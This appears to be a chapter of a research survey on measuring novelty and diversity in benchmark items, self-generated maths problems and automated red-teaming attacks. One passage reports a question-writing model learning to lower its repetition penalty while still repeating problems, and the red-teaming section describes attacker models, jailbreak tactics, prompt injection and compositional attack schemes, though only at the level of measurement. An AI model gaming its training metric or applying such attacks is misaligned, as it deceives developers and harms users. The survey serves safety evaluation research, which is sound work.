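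*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added that comparison. Twelve doctoral students made two separate small edits to each of 279 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset. One edit kept the original solution method and the other was meant to break it, and both changed the answer. Embeddings hardly distinguished the two kinds of edit. A search based on cosine similarity nearly always ranked the original problem first, with an average reciprocal rank (1 is perfect) of 0.995 for edits that kept the method and 0.986 for edits that broke it. The models' accuracies, shown in the table, did distinguish them.

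| Model | Original | Edit keeps the method | Edit breaks the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

For most of the 18 models tested, accuracy fell slightly when the original method still worked on the altered problem and a lot when it didn't. These models are old now, but the pattern is still useful. The larger drop doesn't measure novelty on its own, because the students were also told to make the problems that broke the method require harder skills. The errors are better evidence. Huang, Guo and colleagues inspected 20 wrong answers by o1-mini and attributed about 40% to memorisation, such as applying the old method without checking that it still worked.

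One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell whether an edit has broken the original method. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The original problem asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The edited problem fixes the order of the presentations and asks for the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 again. The correct answer is 1/36, because the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time. A solver can use the whole original solution and add one step. Under the labels for pairs of items, the edited problem is a superset of the original, so whether its method counts as new depends on how one treats combinations.

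The team also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, as a substitute for a training experiment that takes less compute. This helped nearly all the models on edits that kept the method. On edits that broke the method, the example corrected many errors but caused nearly as many, and most models gained less than five points. A developer could similarly put a seed and its solution in the prompt when testing a new item. If the seed's solution helps much more than the solution to an unrelated problem of the same difficulty, the item probably shares the seed's mechanism.

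Later benchmarks have used similar edits. De Silva and colleagues rewrote their maintenance conditions as ordinary prose, which lowered accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across 17 models. They also reversed the comparisons in the conditions, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees", and added "None of the above" as the new correct answer. None of the eight models they tested chose it more than 24% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on the main benchmark, gave the old answer to 63% of the reversed questions. Checking whether answers are correct distinguishes the two versions, because a model that recognises the general shape of a rule passes the original and fails the reversed version. The versions could look like the same question to someone who compared only which options the models chose.

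*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) applies the idea to each model-problem pair. If a model always solves the original problem, the researchers call its success robust when no type of edit lowers its accuracy by more than 10 points, and spurious when some type lowers it by at least 25 points. Six of the seven types of edit keep the answer the same, for example by renaming things or changing the setting. The seventh adds a contradictory premise, so the right response is that no solution exists. For a novelty check, it would be better to report the seventh type separately, since failing when names change is a different problem from overlooking a contradiction.

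### Why the answers can mislead

A low correlation doesn't prove that an item is new. Suppose half of a group of equally able models know the method for problems A and B, and half do not. If knowing it gives a 90% chance of solving either problem and not knowing it gives 10%, the correlation between the two results is 0.64. If careless slips and lucky guesses change these chances to 70% and 30%, the correlation is only 0.16, even though the two problems still share the same method.

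Real data show the same thing. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so every family is a set of restatements. Miller's clustered standard error for one model was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a within-family correlation of about 0.28. Someone who didn't know the items were translations might take that value to mean that each family held ten loosely related problems.

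Sometimes a model can apply a method only when the problem is worded in a familiar way. MetaMath solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set, but only 7% after edits that kept the method. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) reports a similar effect in twelve newer models. When rewriting removed the textbook phrasing from standard computer science problems, average accuracy on the easier class fell from 86% to 56%. On one group of problems about networks, accuracy had been 99% and fell by 52 points. The rewriting process searched for versions that models would fail, so an ordinary paraphrase should lower accuracy much less. Still, a developer who saw only the scores could mistake these rewrites for new problems.

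Asking a model each question several times and averaging the results removes random errors, but not the model's consistent trouble with a particular wording. To address that trouble, the developer can average over several rewordings of each item. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) finds that different kinds of harmless edit act largely like interchangeable noise, which suggests that it matters little which rewordings are used. This may not hold for edits designed to make a model fail.

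The check also needs models that sometimes fail, because if every model solves A to D, the answers don't show which problems belong together. Today's leading models would surely solve all four, so a developer would have to use weaker ones. But two problems that depend on the same skill in a weak model may depend on different skills in a strong one. *Brittlebench* (2026) also describes how, once most models can do a benchmark's tasks, they differ mainly in how sensitive they are to wording. Correlations between items may then reflect wording more than method.

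Models' results on two items can correlate strongly even when neither item restates the other. Two hard problems with nothing else in common may both need a very long answer, and models that run out of space will fail both. If two unrelated questions leaked into the same training set, models trained on it will tend to pass both. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. Some pairs of items stayed linked under every structure of abilities the researchers tried, and the links crossed benchmarks. The strongest involved a test of following instructions and a test of reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Hardy and colleagues suspect that some training practices improve one of these skills at the expense of the other. Such a link would come from how developers train models, and it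 could disappear when they change their methods.

The models on a leaderboard aren't independent samples either, because many are modified copies of a few base models and inherit the same gaps. If 60 of 100 models descend from one that never learned to solve A or to read a bar chart, the two skills will seem related. Using only one model from each lineage avoids most of this effect, but the correlations are noisier because fewer models remain.

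The cause of the correlation doesn't matter for calculating error bars, because items that fail together for any reason make a score less precise. It does matter for judging novelty, so the developer needs control pairs that match the suspected pair in topic, difficulty, format and length, but use methods that people agree are different. If A and D have a $Q_3$ of 0.3 and the control pairs average 0.25, the correlation probably reflects something that all the problems share. If the controls average 0.02 and the estimates are based on several hundred unrelated models, the correlation is good evidence that the theatre problem tests what the farm problem already tested.

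## Evidence from models that write their own maths problems

Flaws in a diversity check matter more when a generator trains on its own problems than when the dataset is fixed, because training can exploit them. A program scores each new problem for repetition, and the score becomes part of the reward that the generator is trained to increase. If rewording a problem improves the score as much as changing its solution method, the generator will probably learn to reword, since that is usually easier. These systems often have no seed problems, so the program compares each new problem with ones the model wrote earlier.

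### A questioner and a solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of one language model, a questioner and a solver, and trained them in turn. Each round has two stages:

1. The questioner writes competition problems, and the solver, whose weights stay fixed, answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The questioner earns most when half of the answers agree with it, which should mean that the problem is at the edge of the solver's ability.
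2. The updated questioner writes 8,000 problems. A program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the solver trains to give the most common answer.

The questioner would earn the most by writing the same good problem over and over, so the reward includes a penalty for repetition. A program computes the BLEU score of every pair of questions in a batch and groups questions into clusters wherever the average distance, one minus BLEU, is below 0.5. If a share $p$ of the solver's answers agree, and the question belongs to a cluster $C$ in a batch of $B$ questions, the reward is

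$$r=\max\Bigl(0,\;1-2\bigl|p-\tfrac12\bigr|-\frac{|C|}{B}\Bigr)$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues chose BLEU because it is fast, and the program repeats this comparison many times during training. A and B have a BLEU score of about 0.17, so their distance is about 0.83. This is well above the cut-off, so they count as different problems under these settings.

The penalty still helped. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 49.07 on seven mathematics benchmarks when trained with it and 45.76 when trained without it, up from about 42.6 before training. So a crude measure of diversity can be a useful training target, at least for a while. The score with the penalty fell to 46.52 in the fourth round, and smaller models peaked earlier.

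The solver's most common answer became less reliable as the problems got harder, but Huang, Yu and colleagues found no consistent link between wrong answers and the models' decline. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its training answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suggested that a loss of diversity might partly explain the decline.

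### Why R-Zero's problems got worse

In *Questioning the Questions* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues examined the maths questions R-Zero had written. They took 200 questions from the solver's fifth-round training data and had GPT-5.6-Sol group them into types that shared the same mathematical set-up and kind of task. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample. In a related analysis, the share of the five largest types rose from 17% in the first round to 69% in the fifth.

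BLEU split the largest type into 22 clusters, which lowers the penalty on each question. If a type fills 20% of a batch, each of its questions loses 0.20 of its reward when BLEU puts them all in one cluster, but only about 0.009 when BLEU spreads them evenly over 22.

But some of the repetition was not well disguised. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, trained R-Zero again and sorted its questions into 128 clusters by embedding. One cluster held 951 questions, almost two-fifths of the total and nearly 50 times the average. Three of the five questions Mishra prints from this run ask for the smallest $n$ that makes $x^n+x^{n-1}+\dots+x+1$ divisible by another polynomial, and differ only in that polynomial. They share nearly all their words, so BLEU should have matched them easily within a batch.

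The small size of the penalty is probably part of the explanation. Even if BLEU found every repeat of a type that fills 20% of a batch, a repeat on which half of the solver's answers agree would still earn 0.80, while a new type of problem on which 70% agree would earn 0.60. The questioner can therefore earn more by repeating a type it has already adjusted to the right difficulty. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) gives the penalty ten times the weight, so a question earns nothing once a tenth of the pool resembles it, but it still relies on BLEU to find the repeats. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's penalty at its original weight.

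Many of the problems were also invalid, because they contradicted themselves, left out a condition or had no solution. One of Mishra's five problems is to find when $x^n+1$ is divisible by $x^2+x+1$, which never happens. According to GPT-5.6-Sol, the share of valid questions in R-Zero's output fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.64% of the questions that passed the filter on the solver's answers were valid. This is probably because the solver's answers to an invalid problem tend to disagree, and both the reward and the filter favour disagreement.

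Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions did any harm. They trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid ones. The solver trained on the original set averaged 46.54 on the mathematics benchmarks, while the one trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91. So repetition wasn't the only cause of R-Zero's decline, and a diversity check alone probably wouldn't have stopped it.

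### Comparing the code that solves each problem

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, February 2026) introduces a system to address two kinds of repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses. One is repetition across rounds, which R-Zero can't detect because it compares questions only within a batch. The other is disguised repetition within a round. Li, He and colleagues found that R-Zero's penalty fell during training while both kinds of repetition rose. This would be expected if the questioner was learning to lower the penalty without varying the problems, although they measured repetition with their own method, which may have errors.

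Their method has a model convert each question into a short Python program that solves it. The instructions forbid names like "apple" and "speed", and require the question's numbers to go in a separate list at the top. A second model embeds the program, and cosine similarity between the embeddings replaces BLEU. One example in the instructions is problem A, with the same 35 heads and 94 legs. Its program solves $x+y=35$ and $2x+4y=94$ and returns $y$. A converter that followed this example would write the same program for B and D, and a different one for C.

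The second part of the system is a memory of past questions. It stores the embedding of every question that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds, and penalises a new question $q$ by

$$\tfrac12\Bigl[\max_{e\in M}\cos(q,e)-0.5\Bigr]_+ +\tfrac12\Bigl[\operatorname*{mean}_{e\in M}\cos(q,e)-0.25\Bigr]_+$$

where $M$ is the memory and a negative bracket counts as zero. The first term discourages copies of a single past question. The second discourages questions that resemble the past output in general, even if they have no close match. The solver also trains on some old questions, which make up 30% of its data, so that it doesn't forget how to do them.

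The need for a memory is clearest in one of the paper's examples of disguised repetition. Three questions ask how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. They differ only in phrases such as "Find the number of ways" and "How many ways can you". Li, He and colleagues present them as repeats that BLEU may miss, but the three pairs have BLEU scores of about 0.63, 0.57 and 0.48, and R-Zero's settings would put all three questions in one cluster. However, R-Zero's program would never have compared them, because the questioner wrote them in different rounds.

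To measure repetition across rounds, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each new question with its three nearest neighbours in the memory. Over five rounds, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero, while under R-Diverse it fell from 59% to 53%. The levels are hard to interpret because GPT-4o was told to count two questions as duplicates if they use the same core technique, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. The trends are more informative, especially R-Diverse's fall, since a growing memory makes close matches easier to find.

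Even so, the comparison may favour R-Diverse, because the search for neighbours used the same kind of embedding that the questioner was trained against. If the questioner learned to write repeats whose programs look different, the search may have missed the originals.

The benchmark scores don't depend on that search. R-Diverse reached 52.59 in its fifth round, while R-Zero peaked at 49.07 and fell to about 42.9. The table shows what happened when Li, He and colleagues removed parts of the system.

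| Version | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.59 |
| No training on old questions | 51.18 |
| Programs, but no embedding of them | 51.05 |
| No conversion to programs | 50.79 |
| No penalty for the average similarity to past questions | 50.64 |
| No penalty for the closest past question | 50.60 |
| Neither program-based step | 50.50 |
| No memory at all | 49.62 |
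| R-Zero | 49.07 |

The memory seems to have mattered more than the programs. The version without a memory, which still compared programs within each batch, beat R-Zero by only about half a point. The version with a memory but without the program-based comparison beat R-Zero by 1.4 points. Much of the gain may therefore have come from comparing new questions with more old ones rather than from a better method of comparison.

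Li, Huang and colleagues found smaller gains when they rebuilt R-Diverse from its description. It beat R-Zero's best score by 0.72 points, compared with 3.52 in the original paper. The two teams graded answers differently and may have differed in some training details, so the comparison doesn't show which figure is right, but it is a reason not to rely on the larger one.

### What a program leaves out

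A program needn't solve a problem the way a person would. Many of the generated problems are to find the smallest integer with some property, and a converter can answer almost any of these with a loop that tests 1, 2, 3 and so on. Two problems that require quite different reasoning could then have nearly the same program. A problem and its paraphrase could also have different programs, if the converter used a formula for one and a loop for the other.

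The converter also hides flaws in the questions. Its instructions are to guess what the writer of an ambiguous or illogical question meant and solve that, rather than complain. In the paper's last example of disguised repetition, one question asks how many ways there are to paint ten houses in a row with three colours so that neighbours differ. The other has 20 houses and ten colours, with the same rule, but also gives each house "a unique color". Taken literally, this is impossible, because there are more houses than colours. Li, He and colleagues treat the two as the same colouring problem, which is reasonable if the aim is to find repetition. But training a questioner against this measure does not discourage it from writing impossible problems.

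### Rewarding unexplored topics

Mishra's own system, Prism (March 2026), gives the questioner a bonus for unexplored topics instead of a penalty for repetition. Before training, a program embeds about 12,500 problems from the MATH dataset and divides them into 128 clusters. During training, it assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count of visits, which carries over from round to round. The count slowly fades, so a neglected cluster can become rare again. The reward is

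$$r(q)=g(p)\,\bigl(1+5\,e^{-n_c/\bar n}\bigr)$$

where $g(p)$ is highest when three-quarters of the solver's answers agree, $n_c$ is the count for the question's cluster, and $\bar n$ is the average count. At the ideal difficulty, a question earns nearly 6 in an unvisited cluster, 2.8 in a cluster with average traffic, and about 1 in one as crowded as R-Zero's largest. Because the bonus multiplies the difficulty score, a question that is far too easy or too hard earns nothing, however rare its topic.

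Before training, the base model's questions covered 89 of the 128 clusters, while R-Zero's covered only 65 and Prism's covered 107. Prism was trained on this same map, however, so its figure mainly shows that the questioner learned what it was rewarded for. Mishra acknowledges that an independent embedding model or another kind of measure would provide better evidence. Because the clusters come from embeddings, a questioner could also cover more of them by applying the same method to different topics.

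The effect on the solver was small. Adding the bonus to R-Zero raised accuracy on 500 test problems from 79.60% to 80.46%, a difference of about four problems. Also starting each new questioner from the latest solver raised it to 81.02%. Changing the bonus's weight from 5 to 1 or 8 reduced accuracy to 78.32% and 78.80% respectively, below R-Zero's. A score near 80% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so none of these differences is strong evidence on its own.

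### Judging a few random pairs

After their diagnosis, Li, Huang and colleagues built R-Quest, which uses a frozen copy of the base model to judge whether two questions are the same exercise. The judge counts them as the same type if they share a distinctive set-up and ask for the same kind of thing, even if the numbers and wording differ. Sharing a broad topic isn't enough. By this rule, A would match a version of itself with 40 heads and 100 legs, but not C. B and D are harder to classify, because the judge has to recognise a car park and a farm as the same set-up.

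A training batch has up to 2,048 questions, or about 2.1 million pairs. Instead of judging them all, R-Quest compares each question with eight others from the batch, chosen at random, for a total of about 16,000 comparisons. A single match reduces the question's reward to zero. If a share $p$ of the other questions are of the same type, the chance of passing is approximately

$$(1-p)^8$$

The program never needs to calculate cluster sizes, because common types are more likely to produce a match. The table compares this with R-Zero's penalty, where the maximum reward is 1.

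| Share of the batch with this type | R-Zero's penalty if BLEU finds one cluster | R-Zero's penalty if BLEU finds 22 equal clusters | Chance of passing 8 comparisons | Chance of passing 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.002 | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.009 | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.014 | 6% | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the judge makes no mistakes. If it missed half of the true matches, a question of a type that fills 30% of the batch would pass 27% of the time instead of 6%. Each question goes through eight comparisons, so if 5% of comparisons produced a false match, a third of the entirely new questions would earn nothing.

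R-Quest also checks validity. Before the loop starts, the solver trains on 1,943 of R-Zero's questions, labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, and learns to return "INVALID" for the invalid ones. During the loop, it gives nine verdicts on each new question. If most of them are "INVALID", the questioner gets a negative reward and the question stays out of the solver's training set. On held-out questions in the tenth round, the solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but its overall accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5% of the questions that R-Quest wrote from the fourth round on to be valid.

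### Ten rounds with and without the novelty check

Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero and R-Quest for ten rounds with the same 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 46.17 on the mathematics benchmarks before training. R-Zero peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth. R-Quest stayed above R-Zero's peak in every round and finished at 51.92. By then, R-Zero's most common answer was right for 2% of its valid questions, compared with 55% for R-Quest, so R-Zero was training its solver almost entirely on wrong answers.

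The novelty check contributed only part of this. Over the first five rounds, the best score was 51.64 with both checks, 51.02 without the novelty check and 50.27 without the validity check. Over ten rounds, the version without the validity check collapsed, while the version without the novelty check declined mildly but stayed above the base model. Another training run might reverse the 0.62-point difference between using both checks and dropping the novelty check, so the mild decline over ten rounds is better evidence that novelty matters.

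R-Quest uses its validity check both to reward the questioner and to filter the solver's training data, but it uses its novelty check only in the reward, so its results don't establish that validity matters more than novelty in general. In the self-play experiments of *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a strict filter on the training data prevented collapse whatever the reward, and none of the rewards tested prevented it without the filter. R-Quest's novelty check might have had a larger effect if it had also removed repeats from the training set.

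A stricter novelty check, with 16 comparisons per question instead of eight, produced more varied questions, but benchmark scores were lower in every round. In the fourth round, the five largest question types made up 16.8% of the set rather than 30.0%. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter check suppressed harder versions of familiar exercises, which the solver could still learn from. False matches may also have contributed. If the judge wrongly reports a match in 5% of comparisons, going from eight to 16 raises the share of new questions that earn no reward from 34% to 56%.

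### How far these results reach

Word overlap fairly clearly fails as a training target, since two separate analyses found that R-Zero's problems became more repetitive while its word-overlap penalty was in force. How much the repetition harmed the solver is less clear, because more of the problems were invalid and more of the answers were wrong over the same rounds. The best available evidence comes from removing one check at a time, which suggests that the novelty check improves the solver's score by between half a point and a few points.

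As with Lee and colleagues' rewards for varied solutions, a better score on a measure that the questioner was trained against is weak evidence that the problems have become more varied. R-Quest has the strongest evidence here because it was evaluated with GPT-5.6-Sol, which was not used in the reward. In that evaluation, the five largest problem types made up 24% of the fifth-round sample, compared with 69% for R-Zero. Prism has the weakest evidence because its reward and its evaluation use the same clusters. A rising reward is even weaker evidence, since *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that rewards can rise steadily while the complexity of the generated tasks becomes unstable or degenerates.

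The judge and the converter could be easier to fool in longer runs. R-Quest's judge never changes, so a questioner that found wording the judge wrongly counts as a new set-up could keep using it. R-Diverse's converter could also be fooled, because adding a pointless condition to a problem might change the program without changing the main idea. Neither paper's results show that this happened, but ten rounds with a small model may not be enough to reveal it.

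All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models would probably write fewer broken problems and judge pairs better, but they might also disguise repeats better. In Huang, Yu and colleagues' tests, larger models also declined, though later than smaller ones. The training problems were all mathematical, although R-Quest's solver also improved at programming, from 58.79 to 62.69. Mathematics suits these methods unusually well because most problems have a single answer, which a program can often compute. Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that comparing programs may not work in subjects that are hard to formalise. A converter could turn a farm problem into two equations, but it is much less clear what program it should write for a request to a chatbot or a scenario that tempts a model to lie.

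## Evidence from red-teaming

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, so its developer can fix the fault. People do some of this by hand, but language models now do much of it. An attacking model writes prompts, the model under test (the defender) answers, and a grader, usually another model, decides whether the answer was harmful. Each successful attack is a finding, and its mechanism is the tactic it uses or the weakness it exposes.

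Scoring attackers by the share of their attacks that succeed rewards repetition. Suppose an attacker knows ten tactics, one of which works 90% of the time and the other nine 10% of the time. If it divides 1,000 attempts equally among them, it gets about 180 successes and exposes ten weaknesses. Using only the best tactic would raise its score fivefold, to about 900 successes, but the developer would learn less because the attacks would expose only one weakness.

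### From word overlap to style

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to find offensive replies. Questions from a plain prompt drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word, because the question-writing model had converged on one pattern. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model produced questions about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers.

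They measured variety with self-BLEU, which can detect a pattern when its words repeat. The score depends on the size of the set, since a text is more likely to resemble something in a larger set. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) therefore draws 100 random subsets of equal size from each set and averages their scores. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still uses self-BLEU as its main diversity score so that its results can be compared with earlier work, and adds embedding distances from each prompt to its seed and to its nearest neighbour.

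Other researchers include diversity in the attacker's reward. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) rewards the attacker for exploring as well as for succeeding. But *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks can be far apart in embedding space because they cover different subjects, even when they use the same style of attack.

OpenAI researchers tried to remove the subject from the measure. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first had a model produce many different goals, then trained an attacker to make several attempts at each. They noticed that attacks with different goals could still follow the same template. Their solution treats part of each embedding as the goal and the rest as the style:

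1. A program embeds an example attack for every goal in the training batch and finds the directions in which these embeddings vary or point. Together the directions form the goal subspace, with projection matrix $P$.
2. For each new attack $p$, it subtracts the part of the embedding that lies in that subspace: $\phi_{\text{style}}(p)=\phi(p)-\phi(p)P$.
3. The attacker's diversity reward is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the style of the new attack and the style of any earlier attempt at the same goal.

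Suppose two attacks have the embeddings (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), where the first two coordinates represent goals. Their cosine similarity is 0.36, so they look quite different. Subtracting the goal components leaves (0, 0, 0.6) for both, which raises the similarity to 1.

The table gives the results for attacks meant to draw unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity scores come from cosine similarities, and a higher score means more variety.

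| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal-specific rewards, one attempt | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, several attempts, overall diversity rewarded | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, several attempts, style diversity rewarded | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

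Training attackers only to succeed nearly eliminated variety in their attacks, and the new rewards restored some of it. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because each attacker did best on the measure it was rewarded for. What remains after the subtraction also includes tone and sentence pattern, so an attack can score as different without using a new tactic. The subtraction may also remove some of the example attacks' style, because the goal subspace comes from those attacks.

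Beutel and colleagues added a penalty for length after finding that the attacker could raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text. They report that the curiosity attacker's prompts seemed diverse by their metrics but were "fairly uniform to the human eye". The attackers that made several attempts achieved the goal in their instructions only 3% of the time, so their findings reflected little of the variety in those goals. Beutel and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a single measure of diversity, and they call for consistent measures.

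A simpler way to exclude the goal is to compare only attacks that share one. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had an attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests and averaged the cosine distances within each request. Attack Diversity Retention divides the total after training by the total before:

$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

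where $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks on request $b$ after $u$ training updates. Three runs with a success-only reward ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the success rate on the first attempt rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the ratio first climbed to 1.41 and 1.66, so someone who stopped early would have concluded that training increased variety. The ratio is useful for detecting a loss, but it doesn't show how many tactics the attacker lost. Even a ratio of 1 would be compatible with one tactic in eight wordings, if the untrained attacker had also used only one.

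### Attacks that work on different models

OpenAI's more recent system relies less on distances between texts. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that specialises in prompt injection, where material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions its user never gave. The paper defines diversity as being able to produce different types of attack, even for the same goal and setting, without collapsing to a single style.

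To measure the diversity of the attacks, the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so the researchers conclude that the attacker found different strategies for different models. Their only other evidence is their own reading of the attacks, which they judged to be highly diverse. The main text gives no diversity score.

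The transfer test has a clear advantage over embeddings, because rewording an attack doesn't improve the result unless it changes which models fail. It is the same idea as comparing test questions by which models answer them correctly, and it has similar weaknesses. If one defender is stronger than another, attacks found for the weaker one will fail on the stronger one even if the attacker uses a single tactic. It is better evidence of different tactics if the attacks found for each defender fail on the other, but even then the attacker may have fitted one tactic to the quirks of each model.

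Training against several defenders seems to help. In Wallace and colleagues' preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With several, an attack that works on one model receives less reward when the next resists it, so training favors attacks that target each model's own weaknesses.

### The effective number of tactics

A more direct approach is to label each attack's tactic and count the results. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. They compared Self-RedTeam, in which one model learns to attack and defend at the same time, with an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. GPT-4o read about 250 attacks from each, along with their seed prompts, and chose each attack's dominant tactic from a published list of 35.

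If a share $p_i$ of the attacks use tactic $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

and $2^H$ is the effective number of tactics. Four equally common tactics give an entropy of 2 and an effective number of 4. This is the Vendi score for labelled items.

| | Self-RedTeam | Attacker trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy $H$ | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of tactics, $2^H$ | 4.6 | 1.9 |
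| Share of the commonest tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Chance that two random attacks have different tactics | 76% | 25% |
| Effective number, harmless seeds only | 4.9 | 3.3 |

The fourth row gives the *Gini–Simpson index*, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares, calculated from the published shares. Rare tactics affect it less than they affect entropy. *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents, reports both kinds of measure so that a few stray hits on rare categories can't make a narrow search look broad. It also calculates them separately for the harm caused, the method and the attack's entry point. An attacker that uses one method to cause ten kinds of harm gets a high score for harms and a low one for methods.

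The last row of the table matters because the attackers rewrote both harmful and harmless requests, using the harmless ones to tempt the defender into refusing. The gap is much smaller for harmless requests, so most of the lone attacker's collapse must have come from harmful ones. Self-RedTeam also kept its range of tactics without the supervised training that normally accompanies its reinforcement learning, with an entropy of 2.08, or 4.2 effective tactics.

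These large differences are good evidence that training the two roles together kept the attacker from relying on one known tactic. The procedure doesn't include human checks of GPT-4o's labels, but random labelling errors would be unlikely to produce a gap this large.

### Breadth is not novelty

Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that Self-RedTeam discovers "genuinely novel" strategies. The tactic counts can't support this, because all 35 tactics were listed before the experiment began. An attacker could reach an effective number of 35 by using them all equally, without inventing anything, while one that invented a powerful new tactic and used nothing else would probably score 1. The procedure as described has no label for attacks that fit none of the 35.

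Five known tactics account for about 99% of Self-RedTeam's attacks in the published figures, which suggests that few of the attacks are novel. There may be something new within those five categories, but the labels alone can't show it.

One of Liu and colleagues' two other arguments for novelty uses perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. The untrained model's perplexity was 8.62 on its own attacks, 20.00 on attacks from self-play, and 24.74 on attacks from the full system. Their main text attributes the 8.62 to the attacker trained alone, but their detailed results assign it to the untrained model. The comparison therefore shows that training changed what the attacker writes, but it doesn't show that self-play produced stranger attacks than training alone. Also, a model usually gives its own output a fairly high probability, and awkward wording can raise perplexity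 as easily as a new tactic can.

Measured by embeddings, self-play attacks were only about 4% more diverse than the untrained model's. There is no tactic count for the untrained model, so self-play may mostly have preserved variety that the other training destroyed.

The other argument is that the defender learned to resist attacks that had worked on it earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of new threats rather than variations. But a defender can also learn to resist variations of a well-known tactic if its earlier training didn't cover that tactic well. Telling the two cases apart requires checking which other attacks stop working.

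### Primitives, composites and variants

A tactic label also works poorly for attacks that combine several techniques, because the judge has to choose one of them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building their attacks from recorded parts, as described in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI. A *primitive* is a single technique, a *composite* is a particular combination and arrangement of primitives, and a *variant* is a composite with every detail filled in, ready to run.

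The scheme has 67 primitives. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something to it, 17 change its form, and six follow the model's first reply. They yield more than 100 million valid variants, so the number of distinct attacks depends greatly on the level at which one counts. Three variants may differ only in formatting and amount to one composite, and two composites may share most of their primitives.

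Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random variants and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer. They called a variant universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in some field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. For Grok 4.5, they found 63 universal variants in the random set and 385 in the expert set. These are not counts of weaknesses, since the whole scheme has only 67 primitives.

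To allow for the overlap, they compare the primitives in each pair of variants, ignoring any that all the variants share. The similarity $\rho_{uv}$ is the number of primitives that variants $u$ and $v$ have in common, divided by the number that occur in either. The effective number of successful variants is then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_v w_v\bigr)^2}{\sum_{u,v}w_u w_v\rho_{uv}}$$

where the weight $w_v$ is the chance that a variant passes both a quick screening and a longer test. Take four equally reliable variants, three of them with the same primitives and the fourth with none in common. The formula gives 16/10, or 1.6. When all the weights and all the similarities are equal, it reduces to the formula for the effective number of test questions, so ten variants with a similarity of 0.5 count as only 1.8.

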